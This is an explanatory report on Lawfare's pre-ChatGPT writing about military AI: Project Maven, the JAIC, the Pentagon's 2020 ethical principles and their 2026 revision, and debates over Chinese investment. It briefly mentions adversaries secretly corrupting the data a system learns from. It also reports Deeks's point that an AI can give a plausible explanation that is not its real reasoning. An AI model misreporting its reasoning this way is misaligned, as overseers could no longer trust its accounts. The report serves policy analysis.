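# Lawfare on AI and national security before ChatGPT, 2017–2022

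## What is Lawfare, and what was the Pentagon doing with AI in these years?

Lawfare is an American online publication about national security and the law. The non-profit Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a handful of Lawfare's contributors wrote about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about its use by armed forces and the contest with China to develop it. The Pentagon had funded AI research for decades, and in these years it set up new programmes to bring machine learning into military use. In 2017 officials in Washington were worried about Chinese investment in American start-ups, and by late 2022 the government was restricting the sale of advanced computer chips to China.

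### The publication and its writers

Benjamin Wittes, Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney founded Lawfare as a blog on 1 September 2010. Wittes had written editorials for the Washington Post, and the other two were law professors. Goldsmith had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and Chesney had served on a task force on detention policy under Barack Obama, according to *Lawfare*, a short profile of the site in Small Wars Journal. In the first post, *Welcome to Lawfare*, Wittes (2010) described the blog's subject as the "nebulous zone" where a government's measures to protect the nation meet the nation's laws.

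In 2010 that mostly meant the legal aftermath of the attacks of September 11, 2001: detention at Guantánamo Bay, military trials, drone strikes and surveillance. *September 11 and the History of Lawfare* (Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes, 2021) describes how the site's coverage then widened. Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency brought in the first large subject with little connection to September 11. Cybersecurity followed, and then the 2016 election and renewed rivalry between great powers. The readership expanded from a fairly small circle of government lawyers to the general public, and the site's reputation shifted from conservative in the Obama years to left-leaning under Donald Trump. The founders wrote that they added the new subjects because the writers were interested in them, not because of an editorial decision.

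AI also seems to have come to Lawfare through individual authors who brought it from their own fields. It was not yet a main topic. In 2021, the three founders listed cybersecurity, immigration, counterintelligence, disinformation, domestic terrorism, health policy, climate change and "so much more" as subjects Lawfare should cover, but they did not name AI.

Law professors, law students, former officials and think tank analysts write much of the site. Most of their pieces are essays analyzing law or policy. Lawfare also posts court filings and government documents and runs podcasts. Some posts mainly introduce longer academic work to a wider audience.

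Three contributors matter most for the early writing on AI. One is Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military and its use of new technology. When The Diplomat interviewed her for *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), she held fellowships at research centres in Washington and Australia and was working on a doctorate at Harvard. Her Lawfare posts draw on Chinese plans and statements by Chinese generals, and often give the key terms in Chinese.

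Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, was a visiting fellow at Brookings when he recorded the Lawfare podcast episode *Jim Baker on AI and Counterintelligence*. His essays are about counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spying, sabotage and covert influence by foreign powers. In *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Baker (2018) recalled that he was the Justice Department's counsel for intelligence policy from 2001 to 2007 and represented the government before the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance.

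Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, was previously the State Department's assistant legal adviser for political-military affairs, according to her profile on a Red Cross blog, ICRC's *Ashley Deeks*. She returned to government in 2021–22 as deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council.

### What "AI" meant to them

These writers had a narrower technology in mind than readers in 2026 will. In *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, Kania (2017) attributed recent progress mainly to machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The most successful branch was deep learning, which uses neural networks made of many layers of simple computing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the network gives the right answers. These networks could recognise objects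 in pictures and were getting better at speech and text.

Kania picked out two milestones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and later Ke Jie, the world's top player, at least a decade sooner than expected. Mayhem won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines had to find and patch software flaws by themselves. Mayhem was the more practical of the two for a national security audience, and the Defense Department bought the technology in August 2017. The department planned to use it for defence, but she noted that attackers could use similar techniques.

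She wrote that AI was still "far from intelligent" and made mistakes that no human would make. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person across the whole range of human tasks, deserved discussion but remained a "relatively distant possibility".

A year later, Baker (2018) took up the definition of AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, warning that he was a lawyer and not a technologist. He started with "a machine that can think" and listed what it needs: hardware, software, devices such as sensors and microphones through which it takes in information and acts, data from which it learns, a great deal of money, and some people who are very hard to find. Computer scientists don't usually include money and staff in the definition. Baker included them because he was considering what a foreign intelligence service might try to steal, corrupt or recruit, and engineers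 matter as much as algorithms for that purpose.

All the AI in use in 2018 was what Baker called narrow AI, systems that perform specific functions such as turning speech into text or recognising a face. He left it to others to decide whether AGI was possible, but argued that whoever achieved it first would hold a large and perhaps permanent advantage. He also argued that the dream of AGI already motivated governments, whether or not it was ever achieved.

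The Pentagon's own advisers had a similar view of the technology. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, found notable progress in classification and prediction, all of which depended on large labelled datasets and heavy computing power. They wrote that the real-world use of deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AI's victories in games, "remain[ed] unclear". They sorted military uses into enterprise AI for the department's internal business, mission-support AI, and operational AI for the field. Only enterprise AI looked achievable at scale in the near term. The algorithms were fragile, companies had tuned them for commercial purposes, and building each one was still something of a craft.

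### Investment reviews, export controls and the order of events

Much of this was dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Software that picks out people in video, for example, works for a shop's security camera and for a drone. The United States had two main legal tools for keeping such technology from rivals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions of American companies that might affect national security, as The Daily Beast's *U.S. May Limit Chinese Investment in Artificial Intelligence* explained when officials were considering tougher rules. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items.

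Kania (2017), in *Beyond CFIUS*, listed the ways Chinese investors were thought to exploit gaps in CFIUS: joint ventures, minority stakes and early investments in start-ups. These investments were more worrying because China was pursuing military-civil fusion, a national strategy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies, so a purchase by an ordinary Chinese company might help the military.

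The United States had no comparable plan. Kania (2017), in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China’s New AI Plan*, observed that Washington had published a research and development plan for AI in the autumn of 2016 but had yet to produce a national strategy. Nor had the armed forces given the subject much weight: before 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), AI was far from being a strategic military priority. The main events from then on came in this order:

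- **April 2017:** the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to find objects in drone video.
- **July 2017:** China's State Council issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **1 June 2018:** Google announced that it would leave Maven, after thousands of its employees had signed a petition against the work.
- **27 June 2018:** the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).
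- **August 2018:** Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).
- **February 2019:** President Trump signed an executive order on AI, and a day later the Pentagon published a summary of its AI strategy.
- **February 2020:** the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, which Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) traced to recommendations by the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory group.
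- **March 2021:** the NSCAI issued its final report.
- **February 2022:** the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and AI Office.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The idea for the JAIC was older than Maven. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research inside the department. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the founding memorandum on 27 June 2018. He approved a classified AI strategy the same month, and an unclassified summary followed on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).

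The JAIC's first director was a different Shanahan, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Project Maven and took over the new office around the turn of 2019. The office had an awkward start because Google had pulled out of Maven less than four weeks before it was created. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* read the strategy summary as a sign that the revolt at Google had not made the administration reconsider.

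In that summary the Department of Defense defined AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. It argued that Chinese and Russian investment in AI threatened to erode America's military advantage, and that if the armed forces failed to adopt AI, their systems would become irrelevant to the country's defence. It made the JAIC the "focal point" of the response and gave it four jobs: delivering working AI tools for important missions; building a common foundation of shared data, reusable software, standards and cloud services; helping coordinate policy, including ethics and safety; and recruiting specialists and training everyone else.

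DARPA and the military laboratories continued to do long-range research, while the JAIC concentrated on putting existing technology to use, which it would do through two kinds of project. In National Mission Initiatives, teams of JAIC staff and experts on rotation from elsewhere in the department worked on problems common to several services. Component Mission Initiatives were run by a single service or agency, with the JAIC only helping.

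According to RallyPoint's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)*, the first two national projects began in January and February 2019. One was predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part is about to fail so crews can replace it in time. The strategy summary mentioned prototypes already under way for aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 and for the Bradley fighting vehicle. The other project was humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. Neither involved choosing targets, and maintenance at least was close to the kind of work RAND's researchers thought the technology could handle.

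The department expected the best ideas to come from users at the "forward edge", far from central offices, but it wanted a central office, the JAIC, to avoid duplication and spread what worked. The JAIC would have to persuade the services or be able to direct them, and the summary contained little about how it would do either. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, complained within weeks that details on execution and funding were "noticeably absent" from both the strategy and Trump's executive order.

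RAND's study provided stronger evidence for that complaint. Congress had ordered an assessment of the department's position in AI, and in December 2018 Jack Shanahan asked RAND for an independent one. Tarraf and colleagues drew on six historical case studies, a review of the department's AI spending, and 102 interviews, 59 of them inside the Defense Department and the rest in other agencies, companies and universities. They found the department "significantly challenged" on every dimension they examined. The strategy lacked baselines and metrics, so nobody could measure progress towards its goals. Data were often missing or unusable, and the department had no clear way to develop or track its AI specialists. Testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would perform safely.

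They wrote that the department had given the JAIC a mandate to spread AI across the armed forces without the "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments" to carry it out, which made success "exceedingly difficult". In practice, the JAIC could not control what the services spent on AI. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019), it could offer them "guidance" but could not direct them.

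The JAIC sponsored the study and had an obvious interest in being told it needed more power, but RAND set out two options rather than simply recommending that. The first would give the JAIC new legal authority over budgets and personnel in the services. This would probably need an act of Congress, and Breaking Defense pointed out that Congress had been moving power over procurement back towards the service chiefs. The second would work within existing law and strengthen the services' own AI organisations. The JAIC's lack of authority was also a fact about the department's structure, whatever anyone thought of the office.

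Shanahan sounded more cheerful in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center when the JAIC was just over a year old. He conceded that the JAIC had taken a while to grow but said it was gaining momentum. In early 2020 the Pentagon also gave it the task of coordinating the new ethical principles across the department. The law firm Crowell & Moring described this role to clients in *The JAIC Rolls Out DoD’s Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

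By July the JAIC had turned towards combat. Nand Mulchandani, then its acting director, said it was devoting "special focus" to joint warfighting, according to the American Security Council Foundation's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations* (2020). That meant tools for the department's effort to connect command and control across all the services.

Another change followed within months. Bassler and Durkee (2021), in *The Next Steps For the Pentagon’s AI Hub*, described a shift to "JAIC 2.0", in which the office would stop mainly building its own products and instead provide AI services and support to the rest of the department. Their first suggestion was to automate back-office work in areas such as personnel, contracts, budgets and logistics. RAND had identified the same sort of work in 2019 as the easiest place to start.

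In February 2022, less than four years after founding the JAIC, the Pentagon merged it into the Chief Digital and AI Office, whose first permanent head, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Senior officials later moved the new office down from the top tier of the department into the research and development organisation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* examines that move.

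Lawfare's contributors seem to have written no essay devoted to the JAIC or to the strategy while the office existed. Kania's 2017 posts predate the office. So does *Predicting Enemies* (2018), in which Deeks urged the military to be open about its use of predictive algorithms, ten months before the Pentagon published its summary of the strategy. Baker's series began in August 2018, but it was about espionage.

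Former JAIC staff later appeared on Lawfare podcasts. In *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI?*, Schneider interviewed Jane Pinelis, who had run testing and evaluation for Maven and then for the JAIC, about how to establish that a military AI system works. In July 2025, Jack Shanahan, by then retired, appeared on *Scaling Laws*, where he and Frazier discussed the cultural changes that AI requires of the Defense Department and challenged the common picture of an "AI arms race" (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025).

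## What dangers did Lawfare's writers see in military AI, and what rules did the Pentagon adopt?

Project Maven was a year older than the JAIC and became much better known. Elsa Kania and Ashley Deeks both used it as an example when they wrote for Lawfare about the dangers of military AI. Kania worried mainly about mistakes, and Deeks about secrecy. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI that addressed some of the same concerns, but its current leadership has openly rejected one of them.

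### How Project Maven worked

Military drones had recorded many thousands of hours of video, and people had to search it for anything important. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. In a memorandum that Deeks cites in her 2018 Virginia Law Review article, he told the team to supply software that could detect objects in the footage, classify them and raise an alert.

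A model scanned the video and marked on the screen any people, vehicles or other objects it detected. It had learned from earlier drone footage what these look like from above. Tadjdeh, in *Google Versus The Pentagon*, describes the aim as alerting human analysts when something of interest appeared. An analyst then decided whether the mark was right and whether it mattered.

Much of what the public knows about how well this worked comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people. Kraus (2026) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and thought readers might wonder whether some of Manson's sources gave her a curated view.

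Maven began when Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, set out to show Work what AI could do with drone footage. A colleague paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration won Work's approval, and he wanted working software in the field by the end of the year.

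The team met his deadline by sending its algorithms to Somalia, where the special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. A contractor then worked with the troops, who came to find the software sometimes helpful for spotting people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were false alarms. That figure doesn't include the people and vehicles the software failed to detect.

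In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites and began analysing text, photographs and security camera feeds as well. The data company Palantir built a platform, later called the Maven Smart System, that displayed the detections alongside other intelligence. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for choosing targets.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed them to the Ukrainians. It often gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location for each target. On some days the corps sent 70 targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267. Kraus reports no error rate for this period, so we can see how heavily the corps relied on the software but not how often the software was right.

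### The protest at Google

Google was one of Maven's early suppliers. When its employees found out, they wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". Their letter asked him to cancel the work and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). About 4,000 people signed it in April 2018 (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles ruling out AI for weapons or surveillance.

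The protest affected Maven less than either side expected. Current and former Pentagon officials told Tadjdeh that Google's withdrawal could be disastrous, but Google's algorithms went on supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place.

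One member of the Maven team later argued that the protest had led to deaths. An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, and he believed they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed better AI for the drone's video feed. Maven had no part in that strike, and nobody can test whether it would have prevented the deaths.

Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it. In 2026 it made a new deal with the Pentagon, which several employees publicly criticised. One of them, Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, complained that the company couldn't veto how the government used its models, Fortune (2026) reported.

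### Kania on ordinary mistakes

Kania published her essay on AI and great power competition in September 2017, before Maven had reached the field. Much of the debate then was about "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. She thought a ban was unlikely to work because the major powers would not give up something they considered critical to their future strength. Her own argument was about uses of AI that hardly anyone objected to.

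The American and Chinese armed forces were both developing machine learning to process intelligence and advise commanders. These systems made errors that were hard to predict, and they would probably make more in complex situations or in conditions their designers had not expected. A vision algorithm might identify a threat in a satellite picture where there was none, or a translation program might garble important intelligence. An adversary might also feed a system false data. Although this software doesn't fire weapons, analysts and commanders act on its output. In a crisis, a commander who acts on a false report could provoke the other side and make the crisis worse.

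Kania accepted that AI might also correct some human errors, since people have biases too. She worried more about cyber operations, where speed would push armed forces to let software act alone. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it exempted operations in cyberspace.

She proposed four safeguards for the major military powers:

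- **Testing:** look for failures that might occur in open, uncontrolled environments.
- **Redundancy:** build in more than one way to check a system's output against the facts, including for systems that only process intelligence.
- **Circuit breakers:** prepare ways to stop or calm things down if systems clash or escalate when nobody intended it.
- **Explainability:** make sure people can understand why a system reached its result, and keep "meaningful human control" whenever feasible.

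She argued that the United States, China and Russia all had an interest in avoiding accidental escalation and might one day commit to these measures to build confidence in one another.

Maven's early record supports what Kania wrote about reliability, but the errors in Somalia don't seem to have misled anyone, because the troops could see that the software was no good and unplugged it. The danger she described is greater when a system is right often enough that people stop checking. That fits Maven better in its later years. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is only one officer's account, but a person working like that is much less of a check than Kania had in mind.

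The evidence on escalation is thinner. Kraus describes no crisis that a Maven error caused or worsened, although the programme's secrecy might have hidden one. American officers were careful about escalation in the Ukraine war, and called the targets they sent "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. That risk came from how useful the intelligence was to Ukraine, so better testing would not remove it.

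Kania also counted Maven among the uses of AI that did not directly involve decisions about lethal force. Within three years the Army was testing it for targeting. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system. He said he expected all of this work to become automated.

### Deeks and the "double black box"

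Deeks published her main argument in 2018 as *Predicting Enemies*, a long article in the Virginia Law Review. Her Lawfare post of 10 April, which has the same title, briefly introduces the article and reprints its abstract. The post also seems to be the only Lawfare essay of the period that discussed the Google protest.

American judges and parole boards already used algorithms to predict whether someone would jump bail or commit another crime, and police departments used them to predict where crimes would happen. Deeks expected the armed forces to want similar tools. The United States had detained at least 150,000 people in Iraq and Afghanistan, and international law required it to review periodically whether to release some of them. The country was also fighting groups such as al-Qaeda, whose members are hard to identify. She found no evidence that the military was studying the courts'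 algorithms. But it had used a program in 2006 to help predict where Iraqi insurgents were placing bombs, and it now had Maven.

In the cases she considered, software recommends and an officer decides, so she was not writing about autonomous weapons. Critics of the courts' algorithms had complained about biased data and results that nobody could explain, and she thought some of these problems would be worse in the military. A defendant can go to court, but military operations face fewer legal limits and less oversight, and much about them is secret.

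She used "double black box" to mean that outsiders can't see what the military is doing, and even insiders often can't tell how the algorithm reached its prediction. She wanted the military to be open about why it used these algorithms, their benefits and drawbacks, the legal basis for using them, and how it would deal with the known problems. She argued that detention and targeting would attract scrutiny anyway, and that openness would improve the military's decisions.

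Deeks also suggested in the Lawfare post that openness might ease concerns like those of Google's employees. That seems optimistic, because she had noticed herself that they objected to any involvement with warfare, whether or not a person made the final decision, and their letter left little to negotiate. The Pentagon instead became more secretive about Maven after the protest. The project has been exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests since soon after the protest, and its budget is classified.

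In November 2018, Deeks took up the related question of whether AI might draw a country into a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) begins with a scenario from the New York Times in which an Estonian soldier on patrol trips and accidentally fires his rifle. A Russian armed robot classifies the shot as an attack, and in less than a second the robots on both sides are shooting at people.

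A Lawfare post introduced *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, an article by Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) for the Journal of National Security Law & Policy. They thought governments would inevitably use machine learning to help decide when to use force. It might make some decisions more accurate and easier to defend. But a government could also abuse an algorithm to commit aggression, or accidentally misuse one and make a worse decision than it would have without one.

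Deeks later developed her idea of the double black box into a book, which she discussed with Alan Rozenshtein on a Lawfare podcast, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). She said secrecy hides a lot from officials too, because most of them see only what their own work requires. She doubted that research into explaining AI would solve the other half of the problem, since a system can produce a plausible explanation that isn't the real one. Rozenshtein pointed out that people do this as well. Deeks agreed, but said Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until it gets closer to the truth, which may be harder with a machine.

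### The five principles

The Pentagon's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles in 2018, according to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board. Over 15 months it consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested its ideas in a classified exercise. When the board presented its draft at Georgetown University, one member said that some of the people it had heard from believed there was no ethical use of AI, CSET reported.

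The Defense Innovation Board issued the draft on 31 October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted an amended version on 24 February 2020. The table compares the final wording, from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, with the draft in the board's *AI Principles*.

| Principle | What the Pentagon adopted | How the draft differed |
|---|---|---|
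| Responsible | Staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. | It also held people responsible for outcomes. |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. | It spoke of avoiding bias that would harm people. |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and how it was developed, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. | It asked this understanding of technical experts. |
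| Reliable | AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life. | It had "robustness" in place of effectiveness. |
| Governable | AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. | It specified human or automatic shutdown and mentioned "escalatory" behaviour. |

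The department changed the board's "should" to "will", which made the principles sound firmer. But it also dropped responsibility for outcomes and the only mention of escalation, the danger that had concerned Kania most. The department did not explain these changes in its announcement.

The principles resemble some of Kania's proposals. Reliability involves testing, governability calls for a way to switch systems off, and traceability is close to explainability. Nothing in them matches her call for a second way to check a system's output. They also do little about the secrecy that troubled Deeks, since traceability is about what the department's own staff understand and does not require it to tell the public anything.

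### Were the principles too vague?

Lawfare seems to have published no essay on the principles between 2018 and 2022, but The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized them for giving little detail about how they would apply on the battlefield. It also objected that "appropriate levels of judgment" could mean many things. The Pentagon had used almost the same phrase in its 2012 weapons directive.

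Maven scanned aerial images for targets, and the Associated Press report in Fortune gave such systems as an example of what the principles covered. The principles set no acceptable error rate, so it's hard to say whether a detector that was wrong more than half the time would have satisfied them. It's also unclear whether an officer who accepts one target after another is exercising appropriate judgment.

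The Defense Innovation Board did not intend the principles to restrict what the department could do, and it put the practical detail in twelve recommendations. The board advised the department to set benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with human performance, and to improve its testing. It also advised the JAIC to sort the department's uses of AI by risk, so that immature or dangerous ones would receive more scrutiny.

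In 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks confirmed that the principles applied to all the department's AI, whatever its scale, according to MeriTalk. In 2022 the department issued a strategy for carrying them out. In January 2023 it revised its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, to require that any AI in such weapons be consistent with the principles and the strategy. The Chief Digital and AI Office also produced tools and training, according to its *Responsible AI* page. Calling the principles "toothless" was fair in February 2020, but less so after the 2023 directive made them part of a binding weapons policy.

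In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The principles in 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have formally withdrawn its 2020 principles, but its leaders now use the term "responsible AI" differently. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. The memorandum, Department of War (2026), does not mention the principles. Its section on "responsible AI" rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

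In a speech about the strategy, he said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful" AI that the department used securely and within the law. This definition drops equity and replaces the board's idea of responsibility, which was that people should answer for what they build and use.

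Defense One (2026) counted ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to remove. His own list omits ethics but includes testing and evaluation, on which the principle of reliability depends. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment".

The principles had the most force in the 2023 weapons directive. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI in the field must be robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability, which leaves room for much of what the board meant by reliable, governable and responsible. The rewrite was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published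 an argument for tightening the directive's definitions and leaving most of the rest alone.

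## How did Lawfare's writers think the United States should respond to China's rise in AI?

Kania argued in two Lawfare posts in June and July 2017 that the United States should concentrate on research funding and talented people, because she doubted that it could keep AI knowledge from China for long. In a four-part series that ran from August to October 2018, just after Congress had rewritten the rules on foreign investment, Baker argued that the country had to protect its data, technology and experts much better than it did.

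### China's plan and military-civil fusion

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set out three steps towards making China a "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030. Kania summarised it for Lawfare eight days later. Under the plan, the government would fund research, promote new products and build an AI industry at the same time, and would recruit leading scientists.

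China also planned to keep learning from abroad while it built its own abilities. The plan encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms, invest in start-ups and open laboratories overseas. The search company Baidu had already bought xPerception, a computer vision company, that spring. In 2016 a Chinese fund had invested in Neurala, a Boston start-up whose software grew out of work for the US Air Force and NASA.

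The military side of the plan depended on military-civil fusion, which has a long history. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy.

Civilian advances can reach the army in several ways. The 2017 plan called for regular channels through which companies, universities, research institutes and the military industry would share resources and results. Separate reforms to military purchasing made it easier for civilian companies to bid for contracts. Some of the technologies in the plan, such as software that coordinates swarms of machines, have both civilian and military uses. The military uses listed in the plan included command decisions and defence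 equipment.

### Kania's case for funding and talent

When Kania wrote her June post, Senator John Cornyn was drafting a bill to toughen CFIUS reviews, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had just told a Senate committee that CFIUS was outdated. Kania agreed, but she thought a better CFIUS would solve only part of the problem.

One reason was that China no longer depended on copying and theft. It did plenty of industrial spying, but it was also producing its own advanced work in AI, supercomputing and quantum information. She cited estimates that China had 43 percent of the world's trained AI scientists and would hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. These figures don't measure how good the scientists or the data were, so they are weaker evidence than the research.

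Her other reason was that AI knowledge is hard to contain. Private companies did most of the leading research, and they had strong commercial reasons to hire, invest and share ideas across borders. Investment reviews and export controls can block purchases and shipments, but they do little to stop engineers from taking what they know to a new job. The United States was also no longer the only important source of new ideas. Kania expected it to keep an edge for a while, but probably not a decisive one.

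She made an exception for hardware. She wrote that reviews of Chinese deals should concentrate on the most sensitive components, including graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training a neural network requires. She didn't explain why they would be easier to control than other AI technology, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

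Elsewhere, Kania worried that poorly targeted restrictions would hurt the United States, for example by driving investment away from American start-ups. She wanted the government to fund long-term research, educate more specialists and compete harder for foreign ones. She also thought the United States could work with China on safety and technical standards, provided that American partners understood how China might use the results under its policy of military-civil fusion.

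### The new law on foreign investment

CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreign investor control of an American business, which left the gaps that worried Kania, such as minority stakes. Williams's (2017) guide, *CFIUS Reform and U.S. Government Concerns over Chinese Investment*, reported that Chinese investment in the United States had tripled to $46 billion in 2016.

Cornyn and senators from both parties introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act in November 2017. It extended reviews to minority stakes in "critical technology" companies if the investor was more than a passive shareholder. It did not ban investment from any country, and Williams thought it was broadly consistent with an open economy.

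In *The Innovation-Security Conundrum in U.S.-China Relations*, Williams (2018) was less sure how officials would apply the bill. It covered technologies that "could be essential" to national security, and he asked how anyone would judge that at an early stage and whether everything related to AI would become off-limits to Chinese venture capital. American companies might lose talent and data as well as money. He still thought stronger reviews were overdue, and he much preferred case-by-case decisions to the sweeping ban on Chinese investment that President Trump had considered.

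Williams also considered how the Chinese government would see this. The Commerce Department had recently threatened to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips, which could have put it out of business. If the US government now thought AI was vital to national security, Xi had good reason to think so too and to spend even more on Chinese technology.

Trump signed the bill on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence act, together with a new law on export controls. The Senate had passed the package 87 to 10 and the House 359 to 54, according to Freshfields' *CFIUS and Export Control Reforms Have Arrived* (2018). Hanke (2021), a former aide to Cornyn, told a congressional commission that the investment law was at its core about "China and technology".

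The law dealt with the minority stakes that had worried Kania, but it left officials to decide which technologies were critical. It also did not cover American investment in China. Thibaut's Lawfare essay *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) gives the example of 4Paradigm, a Chinese company that won a contract from the Chinese army in 2020 to develop a model for battalion and company command decisions. The following year, the American venture capital firm Sequoia helped it raise about $700 million. The US Treasury did not issue its final rule on such investments until October 2024.

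### Baker on what to protect

Baker published his first post two days after Trump signed the law. It was about what foreign intelligence services do in secret, whereas investment reviews cover deals that companies make openly. He warned that counterintelligence officers often lose because they have too many adversaries and too much to protect, so they need to set priorities. He suggested a "heat map" of the country's AI assets that would show how vulnerable each one was and what gaps remained in its defences.

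He thought the mere hope of human-level AI was enough to make states steal, since each would want whatever progress its rivals had made.

In the second post, Baker considered what a thief would want. He put data near the top of the list because, as he understood it, even fairly crude algorithms could do well with enough of it. He thought this might explain the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The files described the lives, families and friends of people with security clearances, including Baker. An AI system could search the files for patterns and weaknesses.

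Baker defined AI broadly to include experts as well as machines, and the rest of the list followed from that definition. A foreign intelligence service might hire an expert through a front company without the expert ever learning who the real employer was. It might also place someone inside an AI company, or secretly corrupt the data a system learned from. Baker wanted companies to find out what AI assets they had and protect them accordingly. He wanted law enforcement and intelligence agencies to know who was working on AI in their areas. Above all, he wanted the United States to fix its poor cybersecurity.

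### Prediction and manipulation

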